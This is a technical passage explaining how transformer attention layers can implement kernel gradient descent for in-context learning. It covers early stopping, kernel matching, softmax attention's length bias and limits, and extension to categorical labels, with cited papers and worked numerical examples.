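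Training can find this kind of compromise in at least one setting. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) analyses a model with T layers whose excess loss is an average of W(1 − αZ)^{2T}, where α is a learned step size, W is a weight, and Z varies between prompts and corresponds to the eigenvalue. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the best α. As T grows, the best α tends to 2/(Z_min + Z_max), where Z_min and Z_max are the smallest and largest values of Z. The prediction then approaches the best possible one, if the context length goes to infinity before the depth does.

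The weights fix the step size in advance, but the largest eigenvalue depends on the prompt. If each pair in the small example appears twice, the largest eigenvalue doubles to 3.86 and the step-size limit falls to 0.52, so a stack with step size 1 now diverges. For n examples and a Gaussian kernel, μ_max reaches its maximum of n when all the inputs coincide. Any step size below 2/n prevents divergence for every such prompt, but convergence is very slow when the inputs lie far apart. A transformer built this way could fail on contexts much longer than those it was designed for.

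### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

Fitting the labels exactly is a bad idea when they contain noise. Kernel ridge regression deals with noise through the penalty λ, and a limited number of layers has a similar effect. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, ridge regression fits the fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels, and l layers of gradient descent fit the fraction

1 − (1 − δμ)^l

Both fractions are close to one for large eigenvalues and close to zero for small ones. When μ is small, they are approximately μ/λ and lδμ, so the total step size lδ corresponds to 1/λ.

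Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, made this connection precise. If no step exceeds 1/μ_max, the fraction that gradient descent fits lies between ½min(1, lδμ) and min(1, lδμ). The ridge fraction with λ = 1/(lδ) has the same bounds, so the two fractions never differ by more than a factor of two. They also proved matching error bounds for the two methods. In one simulation, they fitted a V-shaped function from 100 noisy labels with a constant step. The error fell for about 20 steps, then rose as the fit began to follow the noise.

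*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) gives a sharper comparison for linear least squares in continuous time. If gradient flow stops at time t = 1/λ, its risk (expected squared error) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty λ.

The predictions can still differ noticeably. In the small example, ten layers with step size 0.1 predict 0.77 at the query, while ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 0.60.

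A transformer also cannot adjust its stopping time to each prompt, because it has a fixed number of layers. Raskutti and colleagues compute their stopping time from the eigenvalues of K and an estimate of the noise. A transformer's weights can at best set a total step size that works well on average over the training tasks.

The construction can also give an exact ridge penalty if each layer additionally subtracts δλs_i from the examples' slots, but not from the query's. Each layer then multiplies the errors by I − δ(K + λI) instead of I − δK, and the same geometric series gives the coefficients (K + λI)⁻¹y. The layer would need some way to treat the examples differently from the query, and the step size would have to be below 2/(μ_max + λ).

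### Matching the kernel to the tasks

Suppose the labels, including the unknown one, come from a Gaussian process with kernel k and no noise. The best possible prediction then uses the coefficients K⁻¹y. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their construction approaches this prediction as the number of layers grows, provided the attention function is also k.

The match is essential because adding layers brings a stack closer to the best fit in its own RKHS, and that RKHS may be the wrong one.

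Unlimited depth is just as important. Cheng and colleagues note that with few layers, a different attention function might get closer to the best prediction because it needs fewer steps. They also note that trained transformers often change the inputs between layers, which the construction forbids, and that a mismatched attention function might then still reach the best prediction. The result would also need to change for noisy labels, because a stack of unlimited depth fits the noise along with the function.

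Several heads make it easier to match the kernel. The outputs of the heads in a layer add up, so if head h uses the kernel k_h and first transforms the inputs by a matrix G_h, the layer as a whole uses

k(x, x') = Σ_h k_h(G_h x, G_h x')

The sum of the heads' kernels is also a kernel, and the induction still holds when the sum replaces the single kernel. The RKHS of the sum contains sums of functions from the individual kernels' spaces, so one head can represent a linear trend while another represents a local deviation from it. In the small example, the prediction from one linear head and one Gaussian head approaches 2.66 as the number of layers grows, which is between the single heads' predictions of 3 and 1.27. Cheng and colleagues also mention multiplying kernels, but their theorem covers only sums.

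### Experiments with four attention functions

To test kernel matching, Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers on labels from Gaussian processes. The inputs had five dimensions and lay on the unit sphere, according to the main text, although the appendix also stretches them along randomly rotated axes. The covariance of the labels at two inputs came from one of three similarity functions:

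- linear, x·x'
- ReLU, which is x·x' with negative values replaced by zero
- exponential, exp(x·x')

The ReLU function is not a kernel, because its matrix can have negative eigenvalues. Cheng and colleagues replaced each eigenvalue with its absolute value to get a valid covariance. They trained transformers with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on each kind of label. One set of runs used three layers and varied the number of examples, and another used one to eight layers with either 6 or 14 examples.

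Excluding softmax, the attention function that matched the labels had the lowest error. The weights were trained, so the result is more informative than a test of hand-built weights would be. But the comparison covers only a few functions in five dimensions, and the best attention function was always among the candidates.

Softmax attention was the exception. On exponential labels, a three-layer softmax transformer beat the matching exponential one whenever the context had at least six examples, so the matching kernel is not always the best choice for a shallow network. With 14 examples, the gap was very small from six layers on. With six examples, the exponential transformer was the most accurate from five layers on. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax attention carries out a procedure that needs fewer steps but uses the examples less efficiently. This agrees with *Self-Attention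 as a Covariance Readout* (2026), in which stacked softmax layers approximate gradient steps when the context is long.

With ReLU attention on ReLU labels, the error stayed well above the best possible, and more layers did not seem to close the gap. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a single head cannot easily flip the signs of the negative eigenvalues. The basic construction fails here because, in the error formula above, a negative μ makes 1 − δμ greater than one for every positive step size δ, so the error in that direction grows with each layer.

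Cheng and colleagues tested several heads using 14 examples and a network with one linear and one exponential head. The network matched linear attention on linear labels and exponential attention on exponential labels. It beat both single-head networks on labels that mixed a linear part, which depended on two coordinates, with an exponential part, which depended on the other three. Cheng and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as near-optimal prediction without prior knowledge of the data distribution. They retrained the network for each kind of label, so the experiment shows that one architecture can suit several families of tasks but doesn't show that one set of weights can.

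### Weights at which the training gradient vanishes

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. Cheng and colleagues also study whether training could stop at such weights, and their theorems depend on four assumptions.

The first condition is that, for some matrix Σ, multiplying the inputs by Σ^{−1/2} gives them a joint distribution that doesn't change when they are all rotated together. Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ satisfy this. Second, the same rotations must leave the covariance of the labels unchanged, as they do for Gaussian processes with any of the three similarity functions above and for labels from a two-layer neural network with random weights. Third, the attention function must give the same result when the queries are multiplied by Sᵀ and the keys by S⁻¹, for any invertible matrix S. Linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention meet this condition because they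 depend on queries and keys only through q·k, which these multiplications leave unchanged. Attention based on the distance between q and k does not meet it. Finally, the value matrix must act on inputs and labels separately, with one block A_l for the inputs and one number r_l for the label slot.

With A_l = 0, so that the inputs stay fixed, there are stationary points of the form

W_Q = b_l Σ^{−1/2} and W_K = c_l Σ^{−1/2}

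where b_l and c_l are numbers that can differ between layers. These matrices rescale the inputs so that they spread equally in all directions, and then compare them. If Σ is the identity, this is the construction above, up to scale. More precisely, the theorem states that within this family of weights one can make the gradient of the training loss as small as one likes.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose the current weights belong to the family, and consider any small change to W_Q or W_K. Averaging the change over all rotations gives a change that stays in the family and lowers the loss at the same rate. Moving within the family can therefore lower the loss at a rate at least equal to the squared length of the full gradient. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must get arbitrarily close to zero.

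The theorem gives only a stationary point, which need not be a minimum. With linear attention, setting all the weights to zero also gives a stationary point. With exponential attention, the product b_l c_l sets the bandwidth, and the theorem does not guarantee that this product is equal across layers, so the steps could be gradient steps in a different RKHS at each layer.

A second theorem allows A_l to vary and shows that there are stationary points with A_l = a_l I, where each layer also moves the inputs. The effect is well understood for linear attention, where the layer multiplies every input by I + a Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ for some number a. If a is negative and small enough in magnitude, this shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most. The eigenvalues of Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ move closer together, so the next gradient steps converge faster. Von Oswald and colleagues had found that trained transformers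 beat plain gradient descent through a similar correction. Cheng and colleagues leave the interpretation open for other attention functions, where the earlier argument no longer applies because the kernel is not fixed.

They then trained three-layer transformers with 30 examples per prompt and measured how far W_QᵀW_K was from the predicted form. Most of the matrices converged to that form, whether A_l was fixed at zero or left free. In a few cases the distance levelled off at about 0.2 on their normalized scale, and they could not tell whether training had got stuck or had found a different kind of stationary point. The measure ignores the overall scale of each matrix, so it can't be used to check whether the bandwidth was the same in every layer.

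### Sequences without access to later tokens

In the construction, every example attends to every other example. A language model is usually causal, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Its training text also isn't divided into pairs of inputs and labels. Sander and Peyré (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, adapted the construction to sequences where x_{t+1} = f(x_t), with a different function f for each sequence. Each token is the label of the token before it, and an initial attention layer can use positional information to join the two.

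Each position t stores an estimate u_t of the next token. In what Sander and Peyré call causal kernel descent, one layer makes the change

u_t → u_t − η Σ_{s<t} k(x_t, x_s)(u_s − x_{s+1}) − η k(x_t, x_t) u_t

The sum corrects u_t by the errors at earlier positions, where the next token is already known. The last term shrinks u_t towards zero, because its own target is not yet known.

The matrix of this update is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries k(x_t, x_t). In the cases that Sander and Peyré consider, these are all equal, and the update converges for any step size η below 2/k(x_1, x_1), however long the sequence is. For softmax attention, the step size must be below 2. Without softmax, and with η = 1/k(x_1, x_1), position t reaches its exact final value after t layers.

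However, the estimates in earlier layers can be very inaccurate. For a constant sequence with this step size, the estimate at position 20 is eventually correct, but after nine layers it is off by 48,620 times the token itself. Eigenvalues determine where such a procedure ends up, but for a triangular matrix they give little idea of how it behaves at moderate depth.

The final values also differ from a least-squares fit, so it takes a separate argument to show that they predict the next token. Sander and Peyré prove that the error tends to zero as the sequence grows longer in three cases:

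- f is a rotation or reflection and the attention is linear
- f is a rotation or reflection and the attention is exponential or softmax
- the sequence is periodic, its tokens have length one, and the attention is exponential or softmax

The proofs compare the procedure to the Kaczmarz algorithm, which solves a system of equations by correcting for one equation at a time. At each new token, the procedure removes the part of the remaining error that lies along that token's feature vector. Whether this eventually eliminates the error depends on the sequence, so the theorems cover only special cases.

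The error also went to zero in a simulation with a nonlinear map in four dimensions, which the theorems don't cover. Sander and Peyré then built a six-layer softmax transformer from their construction and trained it further on random rotations and reflections in 15 dimensions. After about 20 tokens, the trained model was more accurate than the untrained construction with unlimited depth. The construction was a good starting point, but training improved on it when there were few layers. All of these sequences are free of noise, and each token depends only on the one before, so they are much simpler than text.

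### Inputs and labels that are functions

Mishra and colleagues apply the construction to tokens that are whole functions. The task is to learn an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. The kernel takes two input functions and returns a linear operator instead of a number. Applying this operator to an error spreads the error over space. The update is otherwise the same.

In their experiments, Mishra and colleagues combined a similarity between input functions with a smoothing operation in space. They tried four similarities: a linear one and three based on the distance between the functions, the distance between their gradients, and the difference between their overall sizes. They fixed the weights at the values from the theorem and averaged the results over 50 random operators. With many layers, the similarity that had generated the data gave the lowest error, as in the finite-dimensional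 case.

They also trained 250-layer networks and found that the query and key operators in different layers became almost proportional to one another. This happened for all four similarities, although they showed only the linear one to satisfy the assumptions of their stationary-point theorem. The test is indirect because they had no explicit formula for the operator Σ^{−1/2} that the theorem predicts, so they could compare the learned operators only with one another.

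## What changes when the weights come from softmax?

The layer-by-layer construction needs an attention function that is a kernel, but language models use softmax, which isn't one. If queries and keys use the same matrix, the exponential inside softmax is a kernel, and a very expressive one, although it gives extra weight to long vectors. Softmax then divides by the sum of the weights, which turns the weighted sum into an average and changes both what a single layer can predict and what a deep stack converges to. Below, the queries and keys absorb the usual factor of 1/√m.

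### The exponential of a dot product

The feature list given earlier for single numbers extends to vectors through the same power series:

exp(x·x') = Σ_n (x·x')ⁿ / n!

Multiplying out each power gives the features. For inputs with two coordinates, they start with 1, x_1, x_2, x_1²/√2, x_1x_2 and x_2²/√2. In general, each feature has the form x_1^a x_2^b / √(a! b!).

Every product of powers of the coordinates is on the list, so every polynomial belongs to the RKHS. Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines*, used this to prove that the exponential kernel is universal on every compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. A kernel is universal if, for any continuous function on the set and any tolerance, its RKHS contains a function within that tolerance of it everywhere on the set. The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which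 polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. The same argument works for any function of x·x' whose power series has only positive coefficients. The Gaussian kernel is universal too, because it comes from rescaling the exponential kernel's feature vectors to length one, which preserves universality.

A fixed power of the dot product is much weaker. For any maximum degree, Steinwart constructs a noise-free classification problem with a gap between the classes on which no polynomial up to that degree does noticeably better than guessing.

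Universality lets the approximating function be a sum of many kernel terms centred anywhere, but attention can centre its terms only at the n inputs in the context, which limits what universality guarantees for in-context learning. The theorem still implies that the matrix K is invertible whenever the inputs are distinct. Functions in the RKHS can come arbitrarily close to any list of values at those n points, and since the lists they attain form a linear subspace, every list is attained. A deep enough stack with exponential attention can therefore fit any labels in the context, but this does not establish how well it predicts between the examples.

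The shared query–key matrix must also map different inputs to different vectors, because a universal kernel cannot give two different inputs the same features. A head that projects its inputs to fewer dimensions cannot distinguish inputs that the projection maps to the same vector.

Even among universal kernels, the function spaces differ. The exponential kernel's first feature is the constant 1, so its RKHS contains the constant functions, while the Gaussian kernel's RKHS does not. For the kernel exp(−|x − x'|²/σ²), Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, showed that the space contains exp(−μ|x − c|²/σ²) if and only if 0 < μ < 2, which excludes constants (μ = 0). *A Kernel-Based Approach for Modelling Gaussian Processes with Functional Information* (2022) extends the exclusion to polynomials. The straight line a person would draw through the small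 example is therefore outside the Gaussian RKHS, although the space contains functions arbitrarily close to it on any bounded interval.

### Long keys get extra weight

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, write the exponential kernel as a Gaussian kernel times two factors that depend on the lengths of the vectors:

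exp(x·x') = exp(|x|²/2) · exp(|x'|²/2) · exp(−|x − x'|²/2)

In softmax attention the query's factor appears in every weight and in their sum, so it cancels. The key's factor remains. The weight on example i is proportional to

exp(|x_i|²/2) · exp(−|x − x_i|²/2)

so an example gains weight by being close to the query and also by being far from the origin.

In the small example, take the query x = 1. The Gaussian weights on the examples at 0, 1 and 2 are 0.607, 1 and 0.607, which are symmetric about the query, and the weighted average of the labels is 1.00. The length factors are 1, 1.65 and 7.39. Multiplying each Gaussian weight by its length factor and dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The prediction is now 1.58, because two thirds of the weight falls on the example at 2, even though the query exactly matches the example at 1.

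| Query | Label in the context | Average with Gaussian weights | Average with dot-product softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 3 | none | 1.79 | 1.95 |

Sharper attention makes this worse. If we multiply all the scores by five, the Gaussian average at query 1 is still 1.00, but dot-product softmax predicts 1.99. For any positive query, the largest input gets the largest score, so very sharp attention puts nearly all its weight on the example at 2.

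If all keys have the same length, the length factor cancels as well and the two averages agree. In *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) assume queries and keys of length one when they equate softmax attention with Gaussian kernel regression. They run their experiments on Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that normalizes its keys and also uses them as queries. In an ordinary transformer, the keys W_K x_i can differ in length. A model might even learn to use the length factor to mark some examples as more important, but the weights would then reflect importance as well as similarity.

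### Gaussian inputs and an unlimited context

One might hope that with enough examples, softmax attention could concentrate on those nearest the query and read off their labels. For the inputs that most of the theory assumes, it cannot. Let the context inputs be independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, with labels f(x_i), and let the scores be βx·x_i. A larger β corresponds to a lower temperature, which normally means sharper attention. As the number of examples grows, the law of large numbers turns the prediction into

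E[f(z) exp(βx·z)] / E[exp(βx·z)]

where z has the same distribution as the inputs. The weight multiplies the density of z, which is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2). Completing the square gives

exp(βx·z − |z|²/2) = exp(β²|x|²/2) · exp(−|z − βx|²/2)

The first factor does not depend on z, so the division removes it. What remains is a Gaussian density centred at βx with the same spread as before. The prediction is therefore

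E[f(βx + g)]

where g is a standard Gaussian vector. Changing β moves the centre, but the average always runs over a cloud of the same width, so the prediction is a blurred version of f at every temperature.

The blur doesn't distort a linear function f(x) = w·x, because the errors on either side cancel. The prediction is βw·x, which is exact at β = 1. For f(x) = sin(3x) in one dimension, the prediction is exp(−4.5) sin(3βx), a wave with about 1% of the original height. The value matrix could multiply the output by 90 to compensate, but a slower wave would need a much smaller factor, and the same weights are used for every prompt. With a finite context, the multiplication would also magnify the sampling error. More heads in the same layer would only add more averages of the same width.

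The length factor causes all of this. With Gaussian weights exp(−β|x − z|²/2), the same calculation gives a cloud centred at βx/(1 + β) with variance 1/(1 + β). At β = 99 the centre is 0.99x, the variance is 0.01, and the wave keeps 96% of its height. Dot-product weights contain the extra factor exp(β|z|²/2), which gives more weight to inputs far from the origin and exactly cancels the narrowing.

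Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study the case where the tokens, each made of an input and its label, are Gaussian. With an unlimited context, the output of a softmax layer is then a linear function of the query plus a constant. For a context of L tokens, they bound the expected squared difference from this limit by a quantity proportional to ln(L)/L^c, where c depends on the weights and on the spread of the tokens, so convergence may be slow.

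*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* gives a related limit on what softmax adds to a single layer. The inputs have covariance I + mmᵀ, with a new vector m in each prompt, and the labels are jointly Gaussian with the inputs. Given an unlimited context, a softmax head and a linear head with the same weights make the same prediction, up to a constant. The best prediction requires dividing by 1 + |m|², which varies between prompts. If |m| has a continuous distribution, no single linear or softmax layer with finitely many heads approaches the best prediction with positive probability. If |m| is the same in every prompt, one linear layer is enough.

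At low temperatures, finite contexts behave differently from the limit. For a query at 1 and β = 5, the weighted distribution is centred at 5, but only about one standard Gaussian draw in 3.5 million exceeds 5. In any realistic context, nearly all the weight would fall on the few largest inputs, so the output would be close to an average of their labels, even though those inputs are far from the query.

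Softmax recovers some selectivity when the inputs form clusters. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, describe the single Gaussian as a case in which the softmax "leaves no trace". For a mixture of Gaussian clusters with means m_k, proportions π_k and a common covariance, an unlimited context gives cluster k the total weight

α_k(x) = softmax_k(log π_k + m_k·Ux)

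where U combines the query and key matrices. Within each cluster the weighting shifts the distribution without narrowing it, as before, but between clusters it depends on the query. Linear attention combines the clusters in the fixed proportions π_k.

The bias towards long keys affects this selection too. Suppose two equally large classes, labelled −1 and +1, have inputs centred at 1 and 3, each with variance 1. A head with U = 1 that compares only inputs and averages only labels gives the upper class the weight 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). The correct probability is 1/(1 + exp(4 − 2x)). At the query 1, in the middle of the lower class, the head predicts 0.76, but the expected label is −0.76. The head's formula omits the 4, which is half the difference between the squared means, so a head of this kind is correct only when the means are equally far from the origin.

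Softmax weights avoid this problem. Gabet and colleagues show that one softmax head can represent the best classifier for two such classes exactly, if its values also depend on the inputs. They also show that two softmax heads are enough for optimal denoising, where the task is to recover a sample from a Gaussian mixture given a noisy copy. Linear attention falls short of the optimum by a definite margin, however many heads it has, because the right correction depends on which cluster the sample came from.

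### What the division does to one layer

Write d(x) = Σ_j k(x, x_j) for the sum of the weights at x before the division. A softmax layer gives example i the weight

a(x, x_i) = k(x, x_i) / d(x)

This function is not a kernel, even when k is a kernel. With the Gaussian kernel in the small example, a query at 0 gives the example at 1 a weight of 0.35, but a query at 1 gives the example at 0 a weight of 0.27. The weights also depend on the rest of the context. If the example at 2 appears twice, the weight of 0.35 falls to 0.32, although neither the query nor the example at 1 has changed.

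The dependence on the query also complicates comparisons with training. Ren and Liu prove that a softmax layer's output equals the prediction of another model after one step of gradient descent on a loss that contains the divisor d(x) as a constant. Because d(x) changes with the query, each query needs its own loss. The theorem therefore describes a separate model for each query, and these models together need not form a single function in the RKHS of k.

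Statisticians call a weighted average of this kind a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Santos and colleagues point out that a kernel in that literature need not be positive semi-definite. Some sparse alternatives to softmax correspond to the Epanechnikov kernel, which is 1 − |x − x'|²/h² within distance h and zero beyond it. With h = 2, its matrix on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 has an eigenvalue of −0.06. The estimator still works as an average, and at query 3 it predicts 2, because only the example at 2 has nonzero weight. But the negative eigenvalue would make a stack of layers built on this kernel diverge for some labels.

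Averaging fixes part of the overcounting in a plain kernel sum. If every label is 5, the prediction is 5 everywhere. Repeating the entire context doesn't change any prediction. A single repeated example still counts twice, but the effect is much smaller. When the pair (2, 2) appears twice, the Gaussian average at query 3 rises from 1.79 to 1.88, while the plain sum rises from 1.35 to 2.56.

Softmax limits the prediction, because an average with positive weights cannot leave the range of the labels. In the small example, one softmax head can never predict more than 2, whatever the query, the temperature or the key matrix. The average also fails to reproduce the labels of the examples in the prompt. At the example labelled 2, the Gaussian average is 1.50 because neighbours with lower labels pull it down. Boursier and Boyer use the same bound in their convergence proof to control the output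 on rare prompts where a single weight becomes very large.

The bound applies to one head whose value matrix copies the labels unchanged. If the value matrix doubles them, the output can reach twice the largest label, but when all the labels are equal, the head predicts twice their value. Two heads can avoid this trade-off. One computes the Gaussian average and multiplies it by 2, and the other weights all examples equally and multiplies their average by −1. The combined weights still sum to one, so the layer predicts constant labels correctly, but some weights are negative. At query 3 the layer predicts 2 × 1.79 − 1 = 2.58, which is outside the label range. At the three examples it predicts 0.01, 1.00 and 1.99, which is almost a perfect fit, but the factor of 2 suits this spacing of inputs and would not suit every prompt.

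### What many softmax layers converge to

Stacking layers is another way to leave the label range. With softmax in place of the kernel, the construction in which each layer corrects the remaining errors still works, except that every correction is divided by the sum of the weights. Cheng and colleagues write this step as

f_{l+1}(x) = f_l(x) + (δ/d(x)) Σ_i (y_i − f_l(x_i)) k(x, x_i)

and note its similarity to functional gradient descent. The limit for many layers comes from a derivation made here, not from a published theorem, so the steps follow in full.

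Suppose the queries and keys use the same matrix in every layer, so that k is the same kernel throughout, and suppose that the inputs are distinct and do not change between layers. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries d(x_1), ..., d(x_n). One layer changes the vector of errors from r_l to

r_{l+1} = (I − δD⁻¹K) r_l

The prediction after l layers is a kernel sum divided by d(x),

f_l(x) = (1/d(x)) Σ_i c_i k(x, x_i)

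where the coefficient vector c is δ(r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_{l−1}).

The errors vanish if the eigenvalues of D⁻¹K are between 0 and 1 and the step size δ is below 2. D⁻¹K has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix D^(−1/2)KD^(−1/2), and these are all positive because K is invertible and has no negative eigenvalue. Each row of D⁻¹K consists of softmax weights, which are positive and sum to one, so no eigenvalue exceeds one. The step-size limit of 2 therefore holds for every such context, whereas without dividing by D the limit depends on the largest eigenvalue of K.

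The coefficients again form a geometric series, which now tends to (D⁻¹K)⁻¹y = K⁻¹Dy. With k_x for the list of similarities k(x, x_1), ..., k(x, x_n), the limit is

f(x) = k_x·K⁻¹Dy / d(x)

The limit is g(x)/d(x), where g is the function of smallest norm in the RKHS that equals d(x_i)y_i at each x_i. At x_i, d(x_i) cancels and leaves y_i, so the limit fits every label.

In the small example with the Gaussian kernel, the sums of the weights at 0, 1 and 2 are 1.74, 2.21 and 1.74. The values to fit are 0, 2.21 and 3.48, and the coefficients are −1.01, 1.00 and 3.01. At query 3 the kernel sum is 1.952 and d(3) is 0.753, so the prediction is 2.59. Running the layers one at a time with δ = 1 gives the same answer:

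| Layers | Errors at 0, 1 and 2 | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50, 0, 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 2 | −0.25, 0, 0.25 | 2.19 |
| 3 | −0.13, 0, 0.13 | 2.39 |
| No limit | 0, 0, 0 | 2.59 |

The prediction is within 0.01 of its limit from layer 8 on. Without the division, the same kernel and step size take until layer 49. The labels 0, 1 and 2 are an easy case because the first layer fits their average exactly and each later layer halves what remains. If the last label is 3 instead, the softmax stack needs 43 layers and the stack without the division needs 52.

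The limit is 2.59 rather than 1.27 because dividing by d(x) compensates for the kernel's decay away from the data. The limit is still a softmax average, but of the coefficients −1.01, 1.00 and 3.01 instead of the labels, so it can leave the range of the labels but not the range of the coefficients. To the right of the data, the prediction continues the line for a short distance, then levels off at 3.01 as nearly all the weight falls on the example at 2. Dot-product softmax with identity matrices has a similar limit, which predicts 2.51 at query 3.

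If all the labels equal some constant, Dy is that constant times the vector of row sums of K, so every coefficient equals the constant, and so does the limiting prediction at every query. Every function in the Gaussian RKHS tends to zero far from the origin, so this limit is outside that space unless the constant is zero. The limit in the small example is also outside it, because it tends to 3.01 far from the origin.

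The exponential kernel's RKHS does contain constants, but the limit usually lies outside it too. Every function of a single number in that RKHS has a power series that converges everywhere. In the small example, the divisor 1 + eˣ + e²ˣ is zero at x = ±2πi/3, so the limit's power series around zero converges only up to a distance of 2π/3, or about 2.09, unless the labels are all equal.

The representer theorem still applies, with a different kernel. The function

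k(x, x') / (d(x) d(x'))

is a kernel, since it only rescales the feature vectors, and f is the function of smallest norm in its RKHS that passes through the labels. This kernel depends on the inputs in the context but not on their labels, so the norm remains a meaningful measure of complexity for the fit. In terms of Gaussian processes, a stack of softmax layers behaves as if the unknown function varied more in regions where the context has few examples. A person who specified the process before seeing the inputs would have no reason to assume that.

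This may help explain a result from Cheng and colleagues. On labels from a Gaussian process with an exponential kernel, their deeper networks did better with exponential attention than with softmax when given 6 examples, but about equally well with either when given 14. The softmax limit is suboptimal for such labels unless d is nearly constant. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, d(x)/n approaches the same value at every x as the context grows, so the two limits agree. But the networks had trained weights and few layers, so the limit can account for only part of the result.

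The derivation fails when queries and keys use different matrices, because D⁻¹K can then have negative eigenvalues. For the inputs 1 and −1, with query and key maps of opposite sign, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.76. If the two labels differ, each layer increases the error caused by their difference.

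## How does the account extend to labels that are categories?

In the constructions so far, each layer computes an error y_i − f(x_i) and spreads it to similar inputs. This subtraction is undefined when the label is a category, such as "positive" for a film review. Numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 would not help, since it would imply that class 2 lies between the other two. A classifier instead assigns a probability to every class. It computes these probabilities from a latent function, which it must infer from the context.

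### The error when the label is a class

Wang and colleagues use the same formula as the output layer of a language model. Each class c has an embedding w_c, a vector that training chooses and that stays the same in every prompt. The latent function f(x) is a vector of the same length, and it changes from prompt to prompt. The probability of class c at input x is

p(c | x) = exp(w_c·f(x)) / Σ_b exp(w_b·f(x))

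This softmax runs over the classes. The softmax inside attention runs over the examples, and a model can have either one without the other.

The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which sums the negative log-probabilities of the observed labels:

L(f) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

To find its gradient, write the log-probability of one label as

w_{y_i}·f(x_i) − log Σ_b exp(w_b·f(x_i))

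and move f(x_i) by a small vector v. The first term changes by w_{y_i}·v. The second changes by E_i·v, where

E_i = Σ_c p(c | x_i) w_c

is the expected embedding, the average of all class embeddings weighted by their current probabilities. The error at example i is therefore w_{y_i} − E_i, the observed label's embedding minus the expected one. If every component of f lies in the RKHS of k, the reproducing property turns these errors into a function, as it did for squared errors, and one step of functional gradient descent is

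f_{l+1} = f_l + δ Σ_i (w_{y_i} − E_i) k(·, x_i)

Real-valued labels fit the same pattern. If their noise is Gaussian, the expected label at x_i is f(x_i) itself, and the error is y_i − f(x_i).

The representer theorem also holds here, with a vector as the coefficient of each example. If we add the penalty (λ/2)‖f‖², the best coefficients are (w_{y_i} − E_i)/λ. Without a penalty, there is often no best fit, because once f gives every example's own class the highest score, scaling f up always lowers the loss. The steps then never converge.

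In the small example with inputs 0, 1 and 2, suppose the first two inputs belong to a negative class with embedding −1 and the third belongs to a positive class with embedding 1. The expected embedding is then tanh(f). The steps below use the Gaussian kernel and a step size of 1.

| Steps | Errors at 0, 1 and 2 | f(3) | Probability of the positive class at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
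| 1 | −0.10, −0.24, 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −0.08, −0.31, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −0.05, −0.23, 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

With more steps, the probability approaches 1, even though the query lies outside the data and only one example supports the answer. Limited depth matters more here than in regression without noise, because nothing else keeps the probability from approaching 1.

### Recomputing the expected embedding

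In the real-valued construction, one slot per token could hold the error, because each layer changed the error by exactly the amount it added to f. With categorical labels, the expected embedding E_i is a nonlinear function of f(x_i), so a layer that updates f must also recompute E_i. Wang and colleagues give each token four slots, for x_i, w_{y_i}, E_i and the current value f(x_i). Each block of their network works in two stages.

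The first stage is self-attention, in which the tokens of the prompt attend to one another. One head compares the inputs, uses w_{y_i} − E_i as its value and adds the kernel-weighted sum to the f slot of every token, including the query. In a second head, attention is so sharp that each token attends only to itself, and the value −E_i erases the old E_i.

The second stage is cross-attention, in which the tokens attend to a separate list, here the table of class embeddings. The current f(x_i) is the query, and the embeddings are both the keys and the values. Softmax attention then outputs Σ_c p(c | x_i) w_c, which is exactly the new E_i.

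The erasing head works with a Gaussian kernel in the limit of very sharp attention. Wang and colleagues expect it to work with softmax too. But dot-product softmax favours long keys, so a very sharp head could attend to a longer input vector and subtract the wrong embedding. To prevent this, the input vectors need equal length, or the scores need a correction for length.

Ordinary language models use the embedding table at the input and the output, but they have no cross-attention to it between layers. If they follow this procedure at all, some other component has to compute E_i, and the obvious candidate is the feed-forward layer, a small neural network that processes each token separately. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cross-attention with such a network and shares its parameters across layers. Training does not force the network to compute the expected embedding,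 so the model can implement the gradient step but is not guaranteed to.

The first step is simpler because, if f starts at zero, every class has the same probability and the expected embedding is the average of all the class embeddings. If that average is zero, the errors equal the label embeddings. Wang and colleagues point out that transformers already encode their tokens this way.

### What the theorem assumes

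Wang and colleagues also look for these weights among the stationary points of training. In their theorem, each layer compares the raw inputs after scaling them by a single number. The assumptions are:

- attention compares only the inputs, and ignores the label embeddings and the estimates of f
- each layer changes only the estimate of f, with the same step size for every component
- rotating all the inputs together leaves their joint distribution unchanged
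- the labels follow the softmax model above, with a true f that depends on the inputs only through their inner products
- every layer has the exact expected embedding

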